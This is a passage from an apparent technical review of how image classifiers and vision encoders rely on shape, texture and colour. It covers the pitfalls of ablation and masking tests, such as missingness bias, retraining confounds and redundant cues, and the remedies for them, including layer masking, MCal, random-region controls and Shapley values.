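The standard ResNet50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy under the bilateral filter, which suppresses texture, and nearly three quarters under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network depends mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. People also found the finer shuffle hardest, but they lost only about a quarter of their accuracy. The coarse shuffle gives less support to the idea that the network relies on shape, since it reduced the network's accuracy slightly less than the bilateral filter did.

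Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. The team counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, a requirement people did not face. When the team accepted whichever category had the highest probability, the figure for the finer shuffle rose from 0.28 to 0.36 for the standard ResNet50, still far below people, and from 0.65 to 0.75 for ConvNeXtV2, nearly the human level.

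The two ResNet50s differ only in training, so their architecture can't explain why one kept 0.28 and the other 0.62. The team suggest that stronger augmentation and longer training teach a network to use a wider range of cues. The higher-scoring network may also have been trained on images similar to the test images. The team list the training recipes of all twelve networks they tested, and eight include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. Those eight networks kept at least 0.44 of their accuracy under the finer shuffle, and the other four kept at most 0.42. The recipes differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that CutMix matters, but the team also warn that augmentations resembling a suppression method could affect the results.

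CLIP came closest to people overall, which Burgert and colleagues tentatively attribute to learning from language. But DeiT, a transformer trained without captions, kept 0.73 under the finer shuffle, so captions probably aren't necessary for most of that robustness. Using a transformer doesn't guarantee a large advantage either, since ViT, another transformer, kept 0.64, about the same as the modern ResNet50.

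The standard ResNet50 also lost more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from the bilateral filter in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, whose distinctive patterns survive shuffling. Average retained accuracy under the bilateral filter was only 0.62, compared with 0.80 in the sixteen-category test. Finer categories may need more texture, since the network has to tell dog breeds apart and not just dogs from cars. The sixteen-category photographs were also easier to classify to begin with.

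Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, testing ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50s on five datasets of everyday photographs. Accuracy held up best when the images kept mainly shape, was lower when they kept mainly texture, and almost disappeared when they kept mainly colour. This agrees with the single-cue results, but the comparison was uneven because the "shape only" images still contained a good deal of texture, while shuffling destroyed most of the layout in the "texture only" images.

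The team acknowledge that their operations reduce a cue without eliminating it and can introduce artefacts. The human participants saw each image very briefly and had to choose from a few categories, so their results may not represent how people normally see.

### Why preference and reliance can differ

The first experiment measures preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two conflict, and the second measures reliance. The results are compatible because a network can prefer texture and still rely more on shape.

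Suppose a network adds up points for each category. In each of 100 ordinary photographs, it gives the right category 2 points for shape. In 60 of them it gives that category another 3 points for texture, but in the other 40, perhaps of plain metal objects, it gives no category any points for texture. The network classifies all 100 correctly.

Without texture, the 2 points from shape are still enough to classify every photograph correctly, so retained accuracy is 1.0. Without shape, the network can only classify the 60 photographs with a useful texture, so retained accuracy is about 0.6, plus any lucky guesses. If an image shows a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network answers "elephant". If the experimenter uses only distinctive textures, the network will choose texture every time. It therefore has a complete preference for texture, but no measurable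 reliance on it, because removing texture doesn't lower its accuracy.

Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a cue-conflict score can't predict what happens when a cue disappears, because a strong cue may be redundant and a weaker one may be the only useful cue in many photographs. *The Shape of Events* therefore treats the two measures separately. Its edge-trained classifier shifted towards shape in the cue-conflict test, and its accuracy also fell faster than an ordinary classifier's as the shuffled image patches became smaller. The two tests agreed, but the paper still reports the cue-conflict result only as a change in preference.

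The distinction also weakens one criticism of the removal method. Kim and colleagues used the test by Burgert and colleagues to calculate preference scores for networks with extra training meant to encourage the use of shape. The scores did not shift towards shape as expected, which the team treat as a failure of the test. But training could change which cue dominates in a conflict without changing how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is missing.

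### Do networks rely more on shape or on texture?

Jiang and colleagues accept that preference and reliance are different, but dispute the conclusion about reliance, arguing that the operations did unequal damage. Burgert and colleagues had checked their operations using scores from 0 to 1. The 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18, while the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52. The standard ResNet50 may have lost more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling destroyed more information.

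Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks on images altered at many strengths, using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape. For a fairer comparison, they matched the two operations on their Semantic Degradation Index, which estimates how much harder an operation makes it to separate the categories. All five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, so the team concluded that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

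This reverses the earlier finding, but the matching may not be the main reason, because the team also replaced both operations. Without matching, at one representative setting of each operation, their ResNet50 kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under distortion (72%), and three of the other four networks showed the same pattern.

The choice of shape operation seems especially important. Grid distortion left a shape score of about 0.12, lower than the 0.18 for shuffling. Yet the ResNet50 in this study kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, while the one in the earlier study kept 28% under shuffling. The networks and photographs weren't identical, but the difference is very large. Distortion lowers the shape score by moving edges, but it keeps neighbouring parts connected. Shuffling cuts those parts apart and mixes them with the background, so a network could tolerate distortion and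 still fail badly on shuffled images.

The index may also favour the texture conclusion. It uses measurements from fixed regions of the image, so distortion can raise it by moving a pattern from one region to another, even if the object remains easy to recognise. The index would then overstate the damage, and a network that coped with the distortion would seem to need shape less than it does. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks and measurements they used.

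The tests don't settle whether these networks rely more on shape or texture, and "shape" may be too broad a term for what the tests disrupt. The evidence about colour is more consistent. Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks and five transformers, and all ten lost less accuracy from grayscale conversion than from either blur or distortion. On average, the convolutional networks kept 91% of their accuracy in grayscale and the transformers kept 96%.

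Colour is more useful when the categories are finer. In *The Shape of Events*, an ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when the images were in grayscale, so it kept 0.84 of its original accuracy. The edge-trained version started lower, at 69.7%, but fell only to 64.6%, keeping 0.93 of its accuracy. A colour test on a few broad categories could therefore underestimate how much the same network uses colour to tell finer categories apart.

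### Which scales of detail networks use

Texture often consists of fine detail, and researchers can measure sensitivity to detail without defining texture. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, adapted critical band masking, a method from hearing research. They added noise to one narrow range of detail at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. Recognition was sensitive to a range if a little noise there was enough.

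Fourteen people and 76 networks classified grayscale, low-contrast photographs with added noise into the same sixteen categories. The noise came in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was double its lowest. People were sensitive to noise only in a one-octave range, typically around 28 to 56 cycles per image. In these 224-pixel photographs, that range corresponds to light and dark patterns that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels. The networks were sensitive to ranges 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so they also made errors with coarser and finer noise that people could ignore.

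The width and central frequency of these ranges, together with overall sensitivity to noise, accounted for 51% of the variation between networks in shape preference on the cue-conflict test. Networks with narrower ranges tended to prefer shape more. But the method adds noise instead of removing detail, and Subramanian and colleagues note that masking with noise and filtering out frequencies give different results even in people.

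They also suggested that networks with narrower ranges might be more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They first examined networks whose training had encouraged them to match human brain activity. Those more sensitive to the human range also resisted adversarial attacks better, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

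Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same sensitivity without the brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the wave patterns outside a chosen range, which made the structure there useless for recognition. Training networks to favour the human range did not improve their resistance to attack and sometimes reduced it. Training them to favour coarse detail helped only modestly. The team concludes that the change in sensitivity is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations rather than the main cause of the robustness.

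### Medical and aerial images

The results so far come from photographs of everyday objects. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50s on medical images and on remote sensing images, which show land from above. They used five datasets of each kind and five of everyday photographs, and corrected retained accuracy for guessing because the number of categories varied between datasets.

On everyday photographs, shuffling did by far the most damage. The medical networks relied more on colour, though how much varied a lot by dataset. Converting images to grayscale caused large losses on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour can be part of the diagnosis. One of the five datasets was chest X-rays, which were already gray, so the average understates the loss on the others. A defence that made a classifier ignore colour could seem harmless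 on everyday photographs but do serious damage on medical images.

The medical comparison is less reliable than the others because some of the networks performed poorly even on the original images. With every category counted equally, their accuracy was only 54% for skin lesions and 44% for retinal scans, so small changes in accuracy can produce large changes in the ratio.

The bilateral filter reduced accuracy much more in remote sensing than in the other two fields. Many remote sensing categories, such as farmland and residential areas, have a characteristic repeating pattern but no particular outline. These networks also lost a good deal of accuracy on grayscale images, probably because colour helps distinguish types of land.

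Pretraining can also change which cues a classifier relies on, even when the training data for the task are the same. When the team pretrained a network on ImageNet before training it on remote-sensing images, the losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and the losses from shuffling grew by up to 7%.

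## When accuracy falls, did the model rely on what was removed?

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted black is unlike anything in most training sets, and a model may fail on it for that reason, even if it did not rely on the missing part.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on these. But new ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

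The speckle itself may have disrupted the original network, or the network may have relied on fine detail that the replaced pixels destroyed and the new networks learned to do without. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same doubt applies to every drop reported so far. The distinction matters a lot if you want to know which cues a model uses, but less if you only want to know whether it will cope with a faulty camera, since it fails either way.

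### Missingness bias

To measure missingness bias, Jain and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they used a cleaner method and left out the tokens for the removed patches. A token is a list of numbers that represents a patch and its position, and a vision transformer can process a set of tokens of any size.

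When half of the patches were black, the ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These errors make some sense, because a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The transformer's predictions stayed spread fairly evenly across the categories.

The team also varied the order of removal, using a saliency map to rank the patches by importance. The ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. This should have done little harm if the model changed its answers only because it lost evidence. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. When the transformer changed its answer, it tended to pick a related category. The saliency ranking is only a rough guide, so some of the patches ranked as unimportant may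 have mattered.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that their ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when they blacked out patches at random than when they blacked out the most important ones first. Averaged from no masking to full masking, accuracy was 0.18 for random order and 0.34 for most important first. Important patches tend to sit together, so removing them leaves one large hole, whereas random removal makes the crossword pattern.

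Jain and colleagues saw similar bias in other convolutional networks and with other fill colours, though it was weaker when the patches were very large. Their main comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches, so they also tested the transformer with black patches. It was still much less biased than the ResNet-50, so part of its advantage comes from the architecture. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

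The bias also affects explanation methods that use masking, such as LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then masked the regions that LIME had ranked highest. If the ranking is good, this should change the network's answer sooner than masking random regions. LIME's ranking did no better than random choice for the ResNet-50, but clearly did better for the transformer with dropped tokens. The ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its LIME rankings were worthless, because this test also used masks and so had the same bias.

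Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure of missingness bias that compares how often a model gives each answer before and after masking. If p_k is the share of intact images that the model assigns to category k, and q_k is the share of masked images, then

bias = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

The bias is 0 if the share of each answer stays the same. Suppose a classifier answers "tumour" for half of the intact brain scans and "healthy" for the other half, but after masking it answers "tumour" for 10% and "healthy" for 90%. The bias is then 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2), or about 0.37.

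Sridhar and colleagues show a case where this kind of shift reversed a correct diagnosis. A vision transformer detected a tumour in an intact scan, but classified the scan as healthy when the team blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Transformers are therefore not immune to the bias, at least with a black fill.

If the masks cover many of the tumours, "healthy" becomes a reasonable answer, but the measure still counts the shift towards it as bias. The measure also misses errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans swap labels.

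### Remedies and their weaknesses

Dropping tokens avoids the choice of fill, but it works only on transformers and removes only whole patches. When a mask cut through a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped the entire patch, so they removed slightly more than intended. Dropping tokens may also help less outside ImageNet. On one of three medical imaging datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that hiding tokens from the transformer lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150.

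Convolutional networks can't skip a patch, because their filters slide over a continuous grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, *layer masking*, instead carries the mask through the network:

1. Before each layer, it blanks out the hidden area and fills a strip just inside the border with averages of the neighbouring visible values. Without this strip, the sudden jump to zero would activate filters that detect edges.
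2. The layer runs as usual.
3. The method updates the mask, counting an output as visible if at least one visible value contributed to it.
4. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole grid, the method averages over the visible part only.

With layer masking, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy above 70% with up to half of the patches removed at random. Its accuracy averaged 58% across all levels of masking, compared with 18% for black patches and 24% for gray ones. Layer masking also helped LIME identify the patches the model relied on. Graying out the twenty patches that LIME ranked highest left accuracy at 33% when it had used layer masking, and at 70% when it had used black patches.

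Layer masking requires full access to the network and a rewritten version of each layer type. Its third step also makes the visible area grow, so a small hole closes after a few layers. For small holes, the method probably works much like a smooth infill.

Another option is to train the model on masked images, so that missing regions are familiar to it. After this training, the predictions of Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 changed much less often under masking, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones. But if a model is retrained only for the test, the results describe the retrained model rather than the one people will use.

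ROAR, the remove-and-retrain procedure by Hooker and colleagues, has this problem by design. It is meant to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, the experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for every method and every amount of removal, which takes a lot of computation.

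A test by Hooker and colleagues shows how much the switch to new models can matter. They generated artificial data with sixteen inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer, and removed the uninformative inputs first. The original model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the informative inputs started to go. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of retraining. But all sixteen inputs shared some random noise, and the original model could use the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it out, so it did depend on them. Retraining correctly showed which inputs carried information about the answer, but wrongly suggested that the original model didn't rely on the others.

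ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add any information about the model, yet the blurred maps got better scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because blurring gathers the removed pixels into compact blobs.

Realistic infilling is meant to make the hole look natural, so that the original model needs no retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* tested this with a fill that estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The experiment ranked eight explanation methods with and without retraining. When a fixed colour filled the holes, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement. With the neighbour fill, the correlation rose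 to 0.84. The better fill therefore removed much of the need for retraining, at least for ranking explanation methods.

Averaging neighbours can only fill a large hole with a smooth smear, and a generative model may redraw what the experimenter removed. Blur has a similar trade-off. Jain and colleagues found that filling regions with a blurred copy of the image reduced the bias, but they could still roughly make out a photograph's category when all of it was blurred. A fill that disturbs the model less may do so partly because it leaves more of the evidence in place.

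Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the model alone and correct the model's output. Their method, MCal, takes the raw category scores z that the model gives a masked image and changes them to

R(z) = Wz + b

MCal learns the matrix W and the vector b from pairs of intact and masked images, so that the corrected answer for the masked image matches the model's answer for the intact one. The training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. The bias grows with the amount of masking, so the team recommend fitting a separate correction for each amount. On the dataset where hiding tokens had lowered the bias to 0.150, MCal lowered it to 0.009. Retraining did better than MCal on brain scans. MCal also needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

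MCal could also conceal some real reliance, because it learns to reproduce the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. Its formula is too simple to recover a hidden tumour, but it could push borderline scans back towards "tumour". The team probably limited this problem by fitting the correction on random masks, many of which leave enough of the evidence visible.

### When the outline gives away the answer

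Most of these remedies deal with what fills the masked region, but the region's shape can also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives an example in which the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and the mask always covers the object. A retrained classifier can get every answer right from the position of the mask. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the masked pixels were unimportant.

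The same paper measured how much real masks can reveal about an image's category. The masks marked the pixels that various explanation methods had ranked as most important in images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. A network trained on the black-and-white masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This leak mainly affects tests that retrain, because the new network can learn from thousands of examples which mask shapes go with which category.

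A network that has never trained on masks can still recognise some objects from the outline of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked whole objects along their outlines and compared the result with that of a scrambled mask of the same area. Black and gray masks reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy much less than layer masking did for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are usually close to black or gray. Someone using a black mask would conclude that the network recognises sunglasses from the face around them, when it may be recognising the shape of the mask.

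The fill can also make the network seem worse at using the surroundings than it is, by providing evidence for a wrong answer. With a black mask over the bird, for example, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training included images with gray patches. It handled large gray areas well, but for categories such as sunglasses it still seemed to use the outline of the gray area.

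### Comparing with a random region

A random-region control measures how much of a drop in accuracy comes from masking in general. The experimenter compares the drop from masking the target to the drop from masking a random region of the same size with the same fill.

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on intact images. Masking the target lowers its accuracy to 60%, a drop of 30 points. Masking a random region of equal size lowers it to 68%, a drop of 22 points. Only 8 of the 30 points can be attributed to the target, because masking almost any region of that size would have lowered accuracy by the other 22.

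The 8-point difference measures how much more the target matters than a typical region, not the model's total reliance on the target, because random regions also contain useful evidence and sometimes overlap the target. With 1,000 images in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±4 points, so the target probably matters more. With 100 images, the margin is about ±13 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Testing the same images in both conditions usually narrows the margin, as does averaging over several random regions per image.

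Sharma used this control on the aircraft classifier. The target was a block of up to 3 × 3 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, at most 18% of the picture, around the spot where an internal feature was most active. Blurring the target block changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. The difference is 17.5 points, so most of the effect depended on which block was blurred.

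The eight features Sharma tested varied widely around the average. For one that mostly responded to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, the figures were 54% and 6%. For one that mostly responded to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, they were 4% and 2%, a difference of one picture out of 50.

Sharma's control may also be too gentle. A random block can land on plain sky, where blurring changes almost nothing, while the target block probably contains a lot of detail. Choosing random blocks with about as much detail as the target would make the comparison fairer. But some random blocks may have overlapped the target, which would make the difference too small.

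The random region should match the target in shape as well as area. Song and colleagues retrained classifiers on bird photographs with half of each image missing. Accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to make up for because their neighbours look much the same. Without retraining, scattered holes can do more harm than a solid one, as Balasubramanian and Feizi's crossword effect suggests. Comparing a solid target mask with a control made of small scattered squares is therefore unreliable with or without retraining. Moving the target's own mask to another part of the image keeps the shape the same.

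In a larger study, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) used random regions. They trained classifiers on five datasets in which they had deliberately created shortcuts. In one, a set of face photographs, most of the blond people were women and most of the others were men. The team estimated which parts of each test image supported the real task and which supported the shortcut, and masked 12.5% of the image at a time.

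Masking the task regions lowered accuracy more than masking random regions in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and architecture. The random regions could overlap the task regions, so the true gap may be larger. Masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or raised it. The strangeness of masked images is unlikely to explain a rise, since it should normally lower accuracy. Achara and colleagues still call their masking tests inconclusive, because the masks make the images unlike the training data.

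### Grayscale and other whole-image operations

Grayscale conversion changes every pixel, so it has no random region to serve as a control, but accuracy may still fall because the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a network has filters that compare the red channel with the green one. In a gray image the channels are identical, so these filters always give the same output. If the later layers never received such a pattern during training, the network may make mistakes even on objects it could recognise by shape. The performance of the undefended robot model that Watanabe and colleagues tested collapsed on grayscale images, and either unfamiliar input or reliance on colour could be the reason.

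The kinds of mistakes a model makes can help separate the two explanations. If a classifier starts to confuse red peppers with green ones, it probably relied on colour. If it starts to put cars, dogs and peppers into the same unrelated category, as the ResNet-50 did with crosswords, the strangeness of the images is the more likely cause. Comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after conversion, as in the measure that Sridhar and colleagues use, would reveal this concentration in one category.

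Converting images only partly to gray can also help. An image 90% of the way to gray looks almost as unusual as a fully gray one, but still contains faint colour differences. If a model does well at 90% and fails at 100%, it was probably using the faint colours.

Training a second copy of the model partly on gray images has the same weakness as ROAR, because the copy may rely on colour less than the original does.

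Familiarity with the altered images can also make a model look less reliant on a cue than an otherwise similar model. The closest evidence is Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment, where graying out parts of the test images did far less damage to a ResNet-50 trained with gray patches. Random grayscale conversion or strong colour jitter during training should have a similar effect on a grayscale test. The broadest jitter that Watanabe and colleagues used could reduce saturation to zero, so the defended robot model could have trained on completely gray images, while the undefended one had not.

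A grayscale comparison between two models is hard to interpret without knowing which augmentations each was trained with. If a model trained on gray images keeps 95% of its accuracy in grayscale, it can manage without colour, but it may still use colour when it is available.

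## When accuracy holds, has the model stopped using the cue?

Suppose a classifier recognises a banana both in colour and in grayscale. There are three possible explanations.

- The model ignores colour. Its output would be the same for a blue banana.
- The model uses colour, but other cues are enough without it. The yellow adds to the evidence for "banana", but the curved shape would have settled the answer anyway.
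- The model infers the colour from what remains. It recognises the shape of a banana, and bananas are usually yellow.

A model that still recognises a banana without colour may ignore colour entirely, or it may just not need colour for that task. An experimenter can separate these explanations by removing several cues at once, giving objects the wrong colour, or setting a task that is impossible without colour. For example, a model that ignores colour will fail to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, but a model that can still use it may succeed.

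### When another cue is enough

A hypothetical model adds up points for the right category. Shape adds 3 points, colour adds 3, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 2. A second model, for comparison, gets 3 points from shape and ignores colour.

| Cues left in the image | Model that uses both | Model that ignores colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6 points, right | 3 points, right |
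| Shape only | 3 points, right | 3 points, right |
| Colour only | 3 points, right | 0 points, wrong |
| Neither | 0 points, wrong | 0 points, wrong |

Both models pass a grayscale test. The model that uses both cues also passes a test that removes only shape, so someone who tried each removal separately might conclude that it used neither cue. *Joint ablation*, the removal of several cues at once, corrects this mistake. The model passes when only shape is removed but fails when colour is removed too, so it must have been using colour in the shape-only test.

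*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the same problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still shatters if one throw is removed, so by a simple removal test, neither rock broke it. Mueller is writing about components inside neural networks, but the reasoning also applies to cues in an image. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. Here, restoring only colour to an image that has neither cue raises the score of the model that uses both cues from 0 points to 3 and leaves the other model at 0.

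Mueller also points out that causes in neural networks are often additive, so each makes a measurable difference by itself. That is true in this example. Removing colour lowers the score from 6 to 3, so the raw scores would show that the model uses colour, even without a joint ablation. But if the model stopped counting at 3 points, removing colour wouldn't change the score. With real images, the score may also fall because a gray picture is unfamiliar.

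Joint ablation is difficult with real images. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, some of each cue remained, which a model can still use. Applying two operations also makes an image less natural than applying one. The most useful comparison is therefore between images with shape suppressed and images with shape and colour suppressed, because both sets look unnatural and they differ mainly in colour.

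### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The *Shapley value* is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In an ablation test, the players are the cues. Let v(S) be the model's accuracy when the image contains only the cues in the set S. Add the cues one at a time and note how much accuracy rises when colour is added. Colour's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order. With n cues, the value of cue i is

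φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of cues in S. With only shape and colour, this becomes

φ_colour = ½ [v(colour) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(shape)]

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, colour's Shapley value in the model that uses both cues is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. Shape's value is also ½. In the model that ignores colour, colour's value is 0 and shape's is 1. The Shapley values therefore distinguish the two models, which the grayscale test could not do.

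However, they don't show whether the cues can replace each other. If the decision needed 5 points instead of 2, the model would need both cues, and removing either would break it. The Shapley values would still be ½ and ½. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls these two cases redundancy and synergy, and notes that the value of an interaction is split evenly among the features in both. A different sum tells them apart:

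v(both) − v(shape) − v(colour) + v(neither)

This is −1 when either cue is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that removing the cue will do any harm. *MinShap* (2026) makes this point about feature selection. A feature may add nothing once all the others are known, yet still have a positive value because it helps when some of them are missing.

The values also depend on how the experimenter divides up the cues. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that the explanation can change depending on which features count as players. Suppose the experimenter splits shape into outline and parts, and either alone is enough for a right answer. The three interchangeable cues now each have a value of ⅓, so colour's value has fallen from ½ to ⅓ although the model is the same.

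Some ablation tests can make a model appear to use a cue that it ignores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) contrasts marginal Shapley values, which describe how the model works, with conditional ones, which spread credit among correlated features. The conditional kind fills in a missing feature based on the features that are present. For example, a model might use only shape to classify a set of fruit photographs in which everything yellow is a banana. If the experimenter removes the shape and fills in one that suits a yellow fruit, the model gets a banana shape and answers correctly. Colour then seems to be enough, although the model never used it. Inpainting could cause the same error if the generator infers the missing object from the colours around it.

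With two cues, the four accuracies in the table are more informative than the Shapley values calculated from them. A summary becomes more useful as the number of cues grows, but each added cue doubles the number of test conditions, so three cues need 8 and ten need 1,024.

### When the model can infer the missing cue

Most objects stay recognisable in grayscale, and many have a usual colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether that colour can still be recovered. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, aiming for five of each, and labelled each kind with one of ten usual colours. They converted the photographs to grayscale and then applied histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values in each picture, to make brightness a weaker clue to the original colour.

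They ran the gray pictures through five vision encoders, networks that turn an image into lists of numbers for other systems to use. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to name each object's usual colour. They tested each probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data. To answer "yellow" for a gray banana, a probe had to rely on something bananas share with other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils.

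With grayscale photographs, the best probe for each encoder identified the colour of 40.2% to 43.8% of the objects. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would have scored 13.98%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher with colour photographs, so the grayscale conversion removed a lot of information. Leftover brightness seems to explain only a little of the remaining accuracy. For four sizes of one encoder, DINOv2, equalising the brightness lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points compared with plain grayscale. The largest size scored 48.0% on the equalised pictures and the smallest scored 41.8%.

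Chen and colleagues also used pictures from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) that show objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. In grayscale versions of these pictures, probes could still recover an object's usual colour but not the false one. The probes must therefore have relied on the kind of object in the picture, not on traces of the removed colour.

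Other probes predicted the object's identity. In the later layers of four of the encoders, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the usual colour of the object that the object probe predicted. This partly links the colour to recognition of the object, but some of the probes' success could come from broader patterns, such as plants usually being green.

These results show that information about usual colours is available inside the encoders, but not that the encoders use it. A probe is a separate classifier trained with colour labels, so it may learn part of the connection between object and colour itself. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is gone. Chen and colleagues found that the usual colour was harder to recover from the vision encoder of Molmo, a VLM, after the encoder had been trained as part of the VLM. But a probe on the first layer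 of Molmo's language model recovered the colour almost as well as a probe on the original encoder.

The team also asked three VLMs for the colour of the object in a gray picture, and they correctly answered "gray" only 15% to 23% of the time. When asked for the object's typical real-world colour, Molmo was right for 44.5% of the objects, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for 4.1%. So at least one of these models could often name a colour it could not see. Asking "What colour is the banana?" is therefore a poor test of colour vision if every banana in the test is yellow.

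Wrongly coloured objects make a better test, because a model that inferred colour from shape would get them wrong, for example by calling a blue strawberry red. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three other VLMs questions like "What color is this strawberry?" The models were right 82% to 84% of the time for recoloured objects, nearly as often as for normally coloured ones (82% to 87%).

The team also asked the models what colour *most* strawberries are. Accuracy was 84% to 87% when the object in the picture had its usual colour, but only 38% to 47% when it had the wrong one. The right answer was the same in both cases, so the models were using the visible colour even when they should have ignored it.

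Recolouring can also test whether a classifier uses colour. If the classifier ignores colour, turning a banana blue should leave all its scores unchanged. A change in the scores suggests that it uses colour, but recolouring can change brightness too, so the experimenter should also compare grayscale copies of the original and recoloured pictures.

### Why a task that needs the cue is decisive

In a cue-dependent task, other cues are not enough to solve the task, and the missing cue cannot be inferred. One example is the choice between a red and a blue ball that Watanabe and colleagues gave their robot. The table shows the expected accuracy under each explanation, assuming the model has the other skills the task requires.

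| | Colour present | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task does not need colour | High under all three explanations | High under all three explanations |
| Task needs colour | Ignores colour: chance. Other cues were enough: high. Infers missing colour: high, if it uses visible colour when available | Chance under all three explanations |

An ordinary grayscale test covers only the top row, where the three explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ in the bottom-left cell. A model that reliably picks the red ball there must be using colour, even if it does well on gray images in other tasks.

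Failure in that cell is harder to interpret, since the model may not understand the instruction or may be bad at picking up balls. Running the same task with objects of different shapes checks for those problems. If the model can pick the cube when asked for the cube but can't pick the red ball, the problem is probably colour. Testing whether a defence caused the loss also requires running the undefended model on the colour task.

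If a model beats chance in the bottom-right cell, the task can be solved without colour. *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025), which tests whether VLMs can read numbers in dotted images like Ishihara plates, shows how this could happen. In one of its colour sets, the usual grayscale formula gives the number's dots an average gray level of about 136 and the background dots about 85. Four of the seven shades used for the number are brighter than every background shade. A model might therefore read the number in grayscale, so a high score on the colour version wouldn't prove that it used colour.

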